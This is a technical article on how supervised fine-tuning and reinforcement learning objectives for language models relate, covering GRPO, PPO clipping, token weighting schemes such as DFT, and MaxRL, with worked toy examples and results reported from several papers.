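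Whether the extra weight on the extremes is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, note that it makes GRPO a biased estimator of the pass-rate gradient, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformed objective to the pass rate itself. But in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable logit, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while the version without division stalled on them. The prompts shared no parameters, so the simulation can't show whether emphasizing hard problems helps or harms a real model's performance on other problems. Bay and Yearick also applied their formula to the pass rates of 215,608 problems in the public Big-Math dataset, and found that the division raised the share of the gradient that went to problems with extreme pass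 rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The average GRPO update also depends on group size, the number of responses sampled per prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 14 samples for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.30 and 69 for one with a pass rate of 0.05.

### PPO's clip

Generating responses is slow, so programs often take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the responses no longer come from the current model, and further steps can push their probabilities much too far. PPO's remedy is a clip. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio

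r = new probability / probability at the time of sampling

and have training maximise the average of

min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage, ε is often 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of it. When the advantage is positive, this quantity stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the sample no longer contributes to the gradient. When the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.8. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, and the gradient still pulls it back.

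At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The clip can take effect only from the second step. GRPO uses the same clip, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues note is inactive when training uses only one step per batch.

If each toy response is a single token, the clip's thresholds are 0.56 for A, 0.348 for B and 0.012 for C. The full step of size 1 took B to 0.381, past its threshold. The clip would not have prevented this, since it removes the incentive to go further once a response passes its threshold but doesn't limit how far a single step can move it. Because the threshold is a ratio, a rare response reaches it after only a small absolute increase in probability. At 20% per batch, C would need 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, even if it appeared in every one.

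In a language model, the ratio usually applies to each token separately, which makes the limit on a whole response much looser. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the response becomes about 80 million times more likely. The upper clip never affects tokens that already had a probability above 0.83, because a 20% increase would take them past 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and the best of several KL penalties scored 0.74. Reusing samples with neither restriction scored −0.39, partly because one task went very badly. The networks were small (two layers of 64 units), so the exact ranking may not carry over to language models, but the results clearly show the danger of taking repeated, unrestricted steps on old samples.

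### The same credit for every token

When the gradient of a response's log-probability is multiplied by one advantage, every token's gradient is scaled by the same number. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every token in a correct response, including those in a pointless detour or a mistake that the model later fixed. It also pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong response, even those in correct steps.

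Although every token gets equal credit, the push on a sampled token's logit is still (1 − p) times the advantage. As in SFT, most of the push therefore falls on the uncertain tokens.

Averaged over many samples, the misplaced credit cancels. The formula in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* covers a series of choices as well as a single one. Applied to tokens, it gives the expected change in a token's logit as

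step size × chance of reaching this point × token's probability × (Q − V)

where Q is the average reward of responses that continue with this token, and V is the average reward of all responses that reach this point. Suppose the model sometimes opens with "Let me think", and its pass rate is 0.30 with or without the phrase. Thirty percent of the responses with the phrase have an advantage of +0.7 and seventy percent have −0.3. Since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3, the pushes up and down cancel. A token that starts a better line of reasoning has a Q above V and gains on average.

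With only eight samples, the cancellation is incomplete, and the probabilities of irrelevant tokens rise or fall by chance. The main drawback of uniform credit is therefore noise, which takes more samples to average out. Williams had already found that REINFORCE was especially slow when one reward arrived at the end of a long episode, and attributed this to spreading credit uniformly over all the earlier steps.

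GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which adds a distortion that more samples don't remove. Each token of a correct 100-token response gets ten times the credit of a token in a correct 1,000-token response, and each token of a wrong response is penalized less the longer the response is. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones. It compares ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO even as the reward's growth slowed, while their length leveled off under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made incorrect answers on the test sets substantially shorter.

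When responses grew longer during RL, as they did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, researchers had often taken this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. These results suggest that the length division may explain part of the growth, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of that one. The same paper also found a division by response length in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's published objective has none.

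## Are the two the same update with different weights?

An RL update that gives every token in a sampled response the same credit is a weighted SFT update on that response. Conversely, several recent papers rewrite SFT as a kind of RL. Their algebra is correct, but some of them conclude more than it supports.

### SFT written as a policy gradient

*On the Generalization of SFT* gives the derivation. Let y* be the demonstration for a prompt x. The SFT gradient for that prompt is a sum over all possible responses in which only one term isn't zero:

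∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by the model's own probability leaves the sum unchanged:

∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Like the policy gradient, the right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. The reward is 1 if a response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and it is multiplied by 1/p, the inverse-probability weight. Replacing one distribution with another in this way is called importance sampling.

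In the toy case, suppose RL rewarded only an exact match with C. The average reward would be 0.01, and the expected changes in the logits of A, B and C would be −0.0070, −0.0029 and +0.0099. Multiplying by 1/0.01 gives −0.70, −0.29 and +0.99, which is the SFT step on C.

With one demonstration, the factor of 100 only lengthens the step. With several, it also changes how much each one counts, since a demonstration with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2. RL with an exact-match reward would maximise the average probability of the demonstrations, while SFT maximises the average logarithm of that probability. (Whether the 1/p factor does harm is the subject of the next section.)

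### What the identity proves

The identity proves that two gradients are equal at the model's current parameters. This is a weak result, because the same multiplication and division would work for demonstrations from any source, as long as the model gives each a probability above zero.

Matching gradients don't prove that SFT maximises a fixed reward. In ordinary RL, the reward for a response stays the same while the model changes. Here, the weighted reward for C falls from 100 to 2 as C's probability, p, rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The average weighted reward over the model's samples is p × 1/p = 1 for every possible model, so no change to the model can increase it. The gradients match only if the program treats the weight as a constant within each step and recalculates it for the next. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) therefore describes this kind of expression as a surrogate for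 the gradient, and not necessarily an equality of objectives.

SFT also doesn't do the sampling in the formula. It starts with the demonstration and computes its gradient directly, so it avoids the noise that sampling responses would add. *GFT* (2026) calls SFT a degenerate form of RL with an extremely sparse reward and high variance, which would be true of a program that sampled from the model until it produced the demonstration. In the toy case, 99 of that program's draws in 100 would contribute nothing and the other would be weighted by 100. For a 500-token response with probability 0.9 per token, it would need about 10²³ draws on average to get one match. *On the Generalization of SFT* presents the RL reading as only "a theoretical lens".

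Applying the identity to each token separately avoids the tiny probabilities of whole responses. But the average is then over the tokens the model might choose next, after a prefix it didn't write. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that sampling single tokens this way doesn't produce on-policy responses.

*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) offers a plainer description of the same gradient. It treats SFT as an off-policy policy gradient, with responses from a teacher and an advantage that is always 1. This keeps the true source of the data in view and needs no 1/p. SFT and RL then share one template:

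update = average over a set of responses of [weight × ∇ log π(y | x)]

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the constant weight of 1 as a defect, a "missing baseline", and proposes subtracting the model's current success probability. In the toy case, the weight on C would become 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, the same as the advantage RL gives C when the model samples it. In RL, subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average is over the model's own samples. A fixed demonstration isn't sampled from the model, so the subtraction shrinks the update on prompts that the model already solves. That may be a sensible way to allocate training, but it changes what the model learns as well as how noisy the learning is.

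### The differences that remain

The template does not specify who wrote the responses, whether any weight is negative, or whether the program draws new responses as the model changes. Common methods combine these choices differently.

| Method | Who wrote the responses | Negative weights | New responses as the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | people or another model | no | no |
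| SFT on the model's own correct responses, once | the model | no | no |
| The same, repeated in rounds | the model | no | each round |
| Policy gradient with 0/1 rewards and no baseline | the model | no | each step |
| GRPO | the model | yes | each batch |
| Policy gradient with a baseline on scored teacher responses | another model | yes | no |

**The source of the responses.** Suppose the toy model writes its own SFT data. Out of 100 samples, it produces A about 70 times, B 29 times and C once. The developer keeps the 30 correct samples and fine-tunes on them. The average push on each response is its share of the kept data minus its probability, which is −0.70 for A, +0.677 for B and +0.023 for C. Multiplying these by the pass rate of 0.30 gives −0.21, +0.203 and +0.007, the same as the expected policy-gradient step from the previous section.

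Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove in general that one step of SFT on the model's own correct samples, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is a step of RL with rewards of 0 and 1. With these rewards, incorrect samples contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient, so it equals the SFT gradient on the correct samples, scaled by the fraction of samples that were correct.

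The two updates match only if the developer keeps every correct sample. If the developer keeps just one per problem, the expected update for each problem is divided by its pass rate. Relative to a problem with a pass rate of 0.30, one with a pass rate of 0.03 then counts ten times as much as it would under RL. This is the same inverse-probability weight as before, with the pass rate in place of the probability of a single response.

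The calculation above never pushed directly against A. RL with a baseline does, because it gives each draw of A a negative weight. This reduces the noise but doesn't change the expected step. The standard deviation of the change in A's logit from a single draw is 0.18 with the baseline and 0.32 with plain 0/1 rewards, so RL without negative weights needs about three times as many samples for an equally good estimate.

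For a single step averaged over many fresh samples, discarding the model's mistakes only makes the update less precise. The update's direction changes when the samples are few or old, or when someone else wrote them. This qualifies the common claim, which Lambert makes in *Q&A 3*, that negative gradients are a huge difference because RL learns from the model's own mistakes and SFT can't. Lambert agrees that the two updates share their core term and that SFT is the "all-positive" special case.

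The blog post *SFT is bad RL* compares the SFT and RL objectives term by term and argues that SFT's main error is to assume a reward of 1 for everything the teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher's response scores 0.5. If the student averages 0.3 on that problem, the response has an advantage of +0.2 and is worth imitating. If the student averages 0.8, the advantage is −0.3, and SFT would make the student worse. The post recommends using the reward where one is available, so that a student copies imperfect examples only while it is weaker than the teacher.

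Suppose the developer keeps training the toy model on the same 30 correct responses, with a learning rate that makes the first SFT step identical to the RL step. After that step, the probabilities are about 0.608, 0.381 and 0.011. The two methods differ from the second step on, because RL draws fresh samples and SFT reuses the old data. The next RL step would lower A's logit by 0.24 and raise B's by 0.23, while the next SFT step would lower A's by 0.18 and raise B's by 0.18.

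The reason is that the old data contain B in the proportion in which the old model produced it. Corrêa and colleagues show that, seen from the current model, each old correct response carries the weight

π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)

where π₀ is the distribution that the data came from and π is the current model. When the model has just written the data, the weight is 1. After one step it is 0.76 for B and 0.93 for C, so further SFT favors B less than RL would. If π₀ is a demonstrator who always writes C, the weight on C is 1/p, and the identity for ordinary SFT comes back as a special case.

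### Filtered SFT in practice

*On the Generalization of SFT* compares methods from several rows of the table. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five sets of mathematics problems. SFT on 100,000 solutions from a public dataset raised this to 18.0%. For the filtered version, the base model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and SFT on the roughly 140,000 correct answers reached 24.0%. The online methods scored higher, with 28.7% for PPO and 32.0% for GRPO.

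One would expect these results if both the source of the responses and the fresh samples matter. But we can't measure each effect separately from the gaps between the results, because more than one thing changes in each comparison. The two SFT runs differ in both the content and number of their solutions. PPO and GRPO differ from filtered SFT in using negative weights, fresh samples and a learning rate fifty times smaller. All of these results also come from one small model that already specialised in mathematics.

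Corrêa and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on its own valid plans over repeated rounds. They gave it 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains, Blocksworld, Rovers and Sokoban. In Blocksworld, for example, the model must restack blocks into a target arrangement. A program checked the plans, and each new generation of the model trained on the valid ones from all earlier generations. After five generations, the average number of solved tasks had risen from 52 to 154 in Blocksworld, from 41 to 206 in Rovers and from 33 to 97 in Sokoban.

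The models were trained and tested on the same tasks, so some of this gain may come from remembering solutions that an earlier generation found by luck. Memory is a less likely explanation for the longer plans. The original model mostly found Blocksworld plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

The experiment also differs from the accompanying proof, which covers only filtering for validity. When a task had several valid solutions, Corrêa and colleagues kept only the one with the shortest plan, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least reasoning, so the selection favored brevity as well as validity. Keeping several solutions per task or breaking ties at random gave worse results.

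Corrêa and colleagues draw a safety lesson from this. People tend to publish the model outputs they like, and developers train later models on text from the web. The public's choices then act as a reward function that nobody wrote down or checked, and that may work against developers' safety training. The planning experiments don't test this possibility, but the argument depends only on selection and retraining, both of which already happen.

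### A lower bound on the reward

The identity compares single steps. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the objectives. They begin by writing the average reward as an average over the source of the data, π₀:

J = Σ_y π₀(y) × (π(y) / π₀(y)) × R(y)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio π/π₀ gives

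J ≥ Σ_y π₀(y) R(y) log π(y) + constant

where the constant doesn't depend on the model being trained. If R is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the sum is the average log-probability of the filtered data, multiplied by the fraction that passed. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a floor under the average reward.

The lower bound equals the true pass rate at the start, when π equals π₀, and the gap between them grows as the model moves away from π₀. In the toy case, both start at 0.30. Filtered SFT ends with probabilities of 0.967 for B and 0.033 for C, which give a pass rate of 1 but a bound of 0.66. A model that gave 10⁻¹⁰ to C and nearly all the remaining probability to B would have almost the same pass rate, but its bound would be 0.47. Filtered SFT preserves the 29-to-1 ratio between the two correct answers because the bound penalizes the loss of C, although the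 reward doesn't.

When the demonstrations come from elsewhere, the model doesn't start at π₀, and the bound may be uninformative from the beginning. If the demonstrator always writes C, the bound guarantees the toy model an average reward of at least 1 + log 0.01, or −3.6. The constant also matters more than some later statements of the result suggest. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without it. The right-hand side is then never above zero, because the logarithm of a probability never is, and the paper's rewards are never below zero, so the inequality holds for every model, good or bad.

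The bound comes from an older method called reward-weighted regression, which Qin and Springenberg trace to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Peters and Schaal in 2007. The method multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward, so rewards can take more than two values. An exact fit gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)R(y). If C earned a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, B would get 0.94 and C 0.06 in the toy case. Sampling from the fitted model and fitting again would double C's odds against B each round, and C would overtake B in the fifth round. If the rewards were equal, B would remain 29 times as likely as C after any number of rounds.

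### The bandit example

Qin and Springenberg use a small gambling problem to show how a loose bound can keep SFT from reaching the best policy. A player chooses between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always does. The data come from a player who chose each lever equally often, and the filter keeps only the pulls that paid. The right lever appears twice as often as the left in the filtered data, so SFT learns to pull the left lever a third of the time. The average reward rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, but further training on the same data can't raise it to the maximum of 1.

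Importance-weighted SFT multiplies each example's weight by q/π₀, its probability under a recent copy of the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated the data. Once the model prefers the right lever two to one, each pull of the right lever counts twice as much as each pull of the left. The weighted data then favor the right lever four to one, then eight to one after q is next updated, and the left lever's share shrinks toward zero. The weighting approximates training on fresh samples because old data count in the proportions in which the current model would produce them.

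Reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the data. For long responses, the ratio q/π₀ can become very large or close to zero, so Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the weights. They also warn that the method can collapse onto a single action, which happens to be the right one in the lever problem.

Qin and Springenberg tried the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with about 1,000 reasoning examples written by another model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of thirty. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. The researchers didn't have the probabilities of the model that wrote the examples, so they used the starting model as π₀, which weakens the link between the result and the theory. *On the Generalization of SFT* later ran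 the method on five other models for one epoch each. The method's average was higher than ordinary SFT's on four and lower on Llama-3.2-3B, so the benefit seems fairly common but not reliable.

### Does repeated filtered SFT count as RL?

Commenters on an AI alignment forum have disagreed about whether SFT on highly rated outputs counts as RL. The dispute began with two OpenAI models from 2022. One commenter wrote that OpenAI appeared to have trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. This commenter described the SFT procedure as a type of RL. Another objected that SFT doesn't identify which steps led to the reward (credit assignment over time), and so doesn't train a model to aim for high-reward outcomes.

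The first commenter then narrowed the claim to exclude SFT on human demonstrations. It still covered repeatedly sampling from the model, rating the samples and imitating the best ones, because that process does move the model towards high reward. The objector replied that the methods differ in several ways and suggested asking separately whether the data are online, whether the method assigns credit to individual states, and whether it converges to a sharp optimum.

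Repeated filtered SFT collects new samples each round, so the use of online data separates it from ordinary SFT. Grouping methods by how they assign credit gives a different division. Suppose an agent has seen three trips: one from town 2 to town 3 with a high reward, one from town 1 to town 4 with a medium reward, and one from town 1 through town 2 to town 5 with a low reward. With Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation, the agent can infer that the best route from town 1 runs through town 2 to town 3, although it has never taken that route. REINFORCE and filtered SFT reinforce only what happened on successful trips, so an agent trained with either would need to try the route first. Both commenters accepted this example, which groups REINFORCE, usually called RL, and GRPO with uniform credit with filtered SFT.

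Whether repeated filtered SFT converges to a sharp optimum depends on the ratings. If reviewers accept everything above some threshold, the model learns to produce typical acceptable answers, and training doesn't favor the best of them. If better answers are more likely to be accepted, each round increases their share. In the lever problem, the right lever's pulls pass the filter twice as often, so the left lever's probability falls to 1/3 after one round, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. After ten rounds, using only ordinary SFT on filtered data, it is 1 in 1,025.

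## Is it good or bad to weight rare targets more heavily?

SFT gives the most weight to the target tokens that the model assigns the lowest probability. Written as a policy gradient, SFT includes a factor of 1/p, where p is that probability. Ordinary RL lacks this factor. *On the Generalization of SFT* treats it as the main flaw of SFT and cancels it, whereas *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) treats a factor of the same form as missing from RL and restores it. Both papers report large gains in mathematics.

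### Cancelling the factor

*On the Generalization of SFT* argues that 1/p becomes huge when the model gives a demonstration a low probability. The gradient then becomes "excessively large", training becomes unstable and the model overfits the rare demonstrations. The proposed remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

L = − Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t, and sg, short for stop-gradient, means that the weight is held constant when computing the gradient. The change takes one line of code. It reverses the weighting used in focal loss, a 2017 loss for object detection that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

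SFT on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's mathematics average from 15.92% to 18.01%, while DFT on the same solutions raised it to 31.58%. On the 2024 AIME, SFT lowered accuracy from 4.2% to 1.9%, while DFT raised it to 6.9%. DFT also had a higher average than SFT on the four other models in the comparison. Training on the model's own correct answers, DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

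### How large the gradient really is

The claim about size doesn't hold for the gradient at the logits. The factor 1/p multiplies the derivative of p, which is p(1 − p) for the token's own logit, so the product is the familiar push of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The gradient over all the logits together has a length of at most √2. (The gradient at the parameters also depends on how strongly they affect the logits, but that dependence contains no factor of 1/p.)

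So DFT doesn't prevent an explosion, but it changes which tokens get most of the training. If the demonstrated token has probability p, the push on its logit is p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.5. SFT pushes a token with probability 0.01 about twice as hard as one with probability 0.5, while DFT pushes it about one twenty-fifth as hard. If C in the toy case were a single token, raising its probability from 0.01 to above 0.5 with steps of size 1 would take four steps with SFT and about 70 with DFT.

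Because p × ∇log p equals ∇p, DFT maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas the probability of the sequence is their product. If both tokens in a two-token demonstration have probability 0.5, the sum is 1 and the sequence has probability 0.25. If one has probability 1 and the other 0, the sum is still 1, but the model can never produce the sequence. DFT's objective therefore allows some tokens' probabilities to fall if others rise enough to compensate.

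Cancelling 1/p for a whole response requires multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole sequence. *On the Generalization of SFT* tried this and got an average score of 15.75%, slightly below the model's score before fine-tuning. The weights were so small and uneven that the model learned almost nothing. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%. Only weighting each token separately worked well, so the comparison with RL on whole responses doesn't explain DFT's success.

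### Strong and weak starting points

Li and colleagues compared SFT losses much more widely, across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They used the family

(1 − p^α) / α

which becomes the NLL as α approaches 0. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which they write as −p, and its gradient is the same as DFT's. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is p^α(1 − p), so a larger α shifts training towards tokens that the model already finds likely:

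| Token's probability | Push with NLL (α → 0) | Push with −p (α = 1) | Push with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

The best loss depended on how much the model already knew about the task. Li and colleagues call this the model-capability continuum and estimate a model's place on it from the average probability of the demonstrated tokens before training. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B cover three points on the continuum:

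| Domain | Average token probability before training | Score before training | Score with NLL | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medical reasoning | about 0.5 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles with words drawn in characters | about 0.01 | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

In mathematics, −p beat the NLL on all four models tested. In medical reasoning, the differences were small, and −p was slightly ahead on one model. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with the NLL and none after training with −p. Its score for how closely its answers resembled the correct ones was 44.9 before training. The score fell to 10.2 with −p and rose to 82.5 with the NLL.

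These domains differ in many ways besides the model's prior knowledge, so a cleaner test keeps the data fixed and changes only the model's size. In general instruction tuning, the NLL did better with a 3-billion-parameter model and −p did better with a 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, −p's advantage over the NLL grew as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also prove that the ranking of the two losses reverses between strong and weak models, but the proof uses a simplified setting and compares only how fast each loss improves the model at the start of training.

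DFT's trouble with facts fits the same pattern. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, *On the Generalization of SFT* found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If the model doesn't know a fact, the tokens that state it have low probabilities, and DFT barely trains on them.

Li and colleagues think unlikely tokens hurt a model that is already good at mathematics because they are mostly noise to it. Keeping the NLL but dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as −p. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.0% with this cutoff and 32.8% with −p, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.2% with the cutoff and 36.5% with −p.

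Noise may not be the whole explanation. On the smaller model, training only on the tenth of the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability beat ordinary SFT on all of them. The model probably learned little new mathematics from tokens it already predicted so well. The training may instead have made it more consistent at what it could already do. That would raise scores in tests like those in *On the Generalization of SFT*, which sample answers from the model's unaltered probabilities. Sampling this way produces more stray errors when the model's probability is spread over more tokens.

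### Where self-adjusting weights lead

DFT takes its weights from the model in training, so a token that gains probability also gains weight. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out where this leads. Take the ten people from earlier, whose shares SFT matches with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and treat each response as a single token. DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated response, which is

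0.1 × π(A) + 0.6 × π(B) + 0.3 × π(C)

This is highest when B has probability 1. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that DFT ends with all the probability on the most common next token in the data, if each round of training reaches its optimum before the weights change. Real training takes much smaller steps, but it moved in the same direction in their measurements. DFT sharply reduced the entropy of the model's predictions and moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did.

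*PriFT* (2026) found the same thing in individual tokens. Many that started out likely moved quickly towards a probability of 1, while many unlikely ones stayed near 0. To correct this, the paper takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. This removes the feedback and gives training a fixed target, in which each token's probability is proportional to its share of the data times its original probability. In the ten-person example, that target is 0.28 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.01 for C. C stays low even though three of the ten people wrote it, because the original model rarely produced it.

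Hu and colleagues also use a frozen copy, but they give it extra information about the solution, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. By Bayes' rule, a token's weight is then its original probability times the factor by which it raises the copy's probability of the right answer. Suppose two tokens each have an original probability of 0.05. One raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, so its weight is 0.15. The other leaves that probability unchanged, so its weight is 0.05. Unlike p, the weight therefore partly reflects whether an unlikely token is useful. This method beat SFT and the other token weightings in the main mathematics and coding tests.

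Another way to limit the drift is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. The model scored 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after DFT with a KL penalty. The penalty alone doesn't explain the gain, because SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0%. More data also helped DFT, which scored 38.1% with 100,000 questions, compared with 35.7% for SFT.

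In an independent test, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* trained three models with several kinds of token weights. In mathematics, DFT clearly beat plain SFT on all three, scoring 34.7% to 20.0% on Qwen3-4B-Base. On code, it did better than plain SFT on one model and worse on two, including Qwen3-4B-Base, where it scored 40.0% to SFT's 45.7%. EAFT, which weakens the update where the model is confident in a different token from the one in the demonstration, did about as well as plain SFT in mathematics. If DFT's advantage came only from ignoring demonstrations that contradict a confident model, EAFT should have gained more.

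All these methods multiply the same SFT update by a weight that is never negative. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that such a weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards a demonstrated token but can't reverse it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) adds that the weight doesn't specify where the rest of the probability should go. For example, a smaller push towards "Therefore" doesn't indicate that "So" would be a good alternative. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) also uses nonnegative weights, but bases them on the gap between the logit of the demonstrated token and that of its strongest competitor. It gives the most weight to tokens with intermediate gaps, and less to those the model has already learned well or barely supports.

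### Restoring the factor in RL

Tajwar and colleagues start from the pass rate, written P here to distinguish it from the token probability p. Ordinary RL maximises the average of P over the prompts. If each response is either right or wrong, P is the likelihood of a correct outcome, and supervised learning would maximise its logarithm. The gradient of log P is ∇P / P, which contains the inverse-probability weight 1/P. They think RL uses P instead of log P only because it isn't possible to differentiate through the sampling of responses.

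The two objectives are connected by a series:

log P = log(1 − (1 − P)) = −(1 − P) − (1 − P)²/2 − (1 − P)³/3 − …

The term (1 − P)ᵏ is the probability that k samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. The gradient is therefore

∇log P = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most for hard prompts, where a correct response may appear only after many samples.

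All the terms can be estimated together, which is simpler than estimating each one separately. The gradient of P is the sum of π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) over the correct responses. Dividing it by P gives the average of ∇log π(y | x) over correct responses. If K of N samples are correct, REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards sums ∇log π(y | x) over the correct samples and divides by N. Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (MaxRL) divides the same sum by K.

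When no sample is correct, MaxRL makes no update. This happens with probability (1 − P)ᴺ, so the expected update is

[1 − (1 − P)ᴺ] / P × ∇P

This is exactly the first N terms of the series. In ordinary RL, drawing more samples only makes the estimate less noisy, while in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to log P. The practical version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also skips groups with no correct response, which removes one term from the series.

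Each method's average update is therefore ∇P times a weight that depends on the pass rate:

| Objective | Weight on ∇P | P = 0.01 | P = 0.30 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with a large group | 1/√(P(1 − P)) | 10.1 | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL with 16 samples | [1 − (1 − P)¹⁶]/P | 14.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/P | 100 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The practical version of MaxRL, which has one term fewer, has a weight of 14.0 at a pass rate of 0.01. Unlike MaxRL's weight, GRPO's also rises for very easy prompts. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this rise contributes to the decline in pass@k that often follows GRPO training.

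When the pass rate is low, ∇P is itself small, so even a weight of 100 doesn't make the update excessively large. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists how strongly each method pushes correct responses up and incorrect ones down. The strength is P(1 − P) for expected reward, √(P(1 − P)) for GRPO and 1 − P for the full likelihood. At a pass rate of 0.01, these come to 0.0099, 0.099 and 0.99. As in SFT, the 1/P weight cancels a factor of P already in the gradient, so the strength never exceeds 1.

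### How well MaxRL works

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, because the exact likelihood is computable there. They trained a classifier with a reward of 1 for the correct label. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training.

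They then trained a small transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different mazes so that it never had to repeat one. MaxRL did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO did with 128. RLOO is a policy gradient method that maximises expected reward. MaxRL with 16 samples also did better than GRPO with 128.

MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear when data were scarce. A 360-million-parameter model was trained on the same GSM8K problems for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, while MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at around 30 and ended higher. Its pass@k also declined much less than theirs.

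The largest models tested were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It also improved on the original model's pass@k in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

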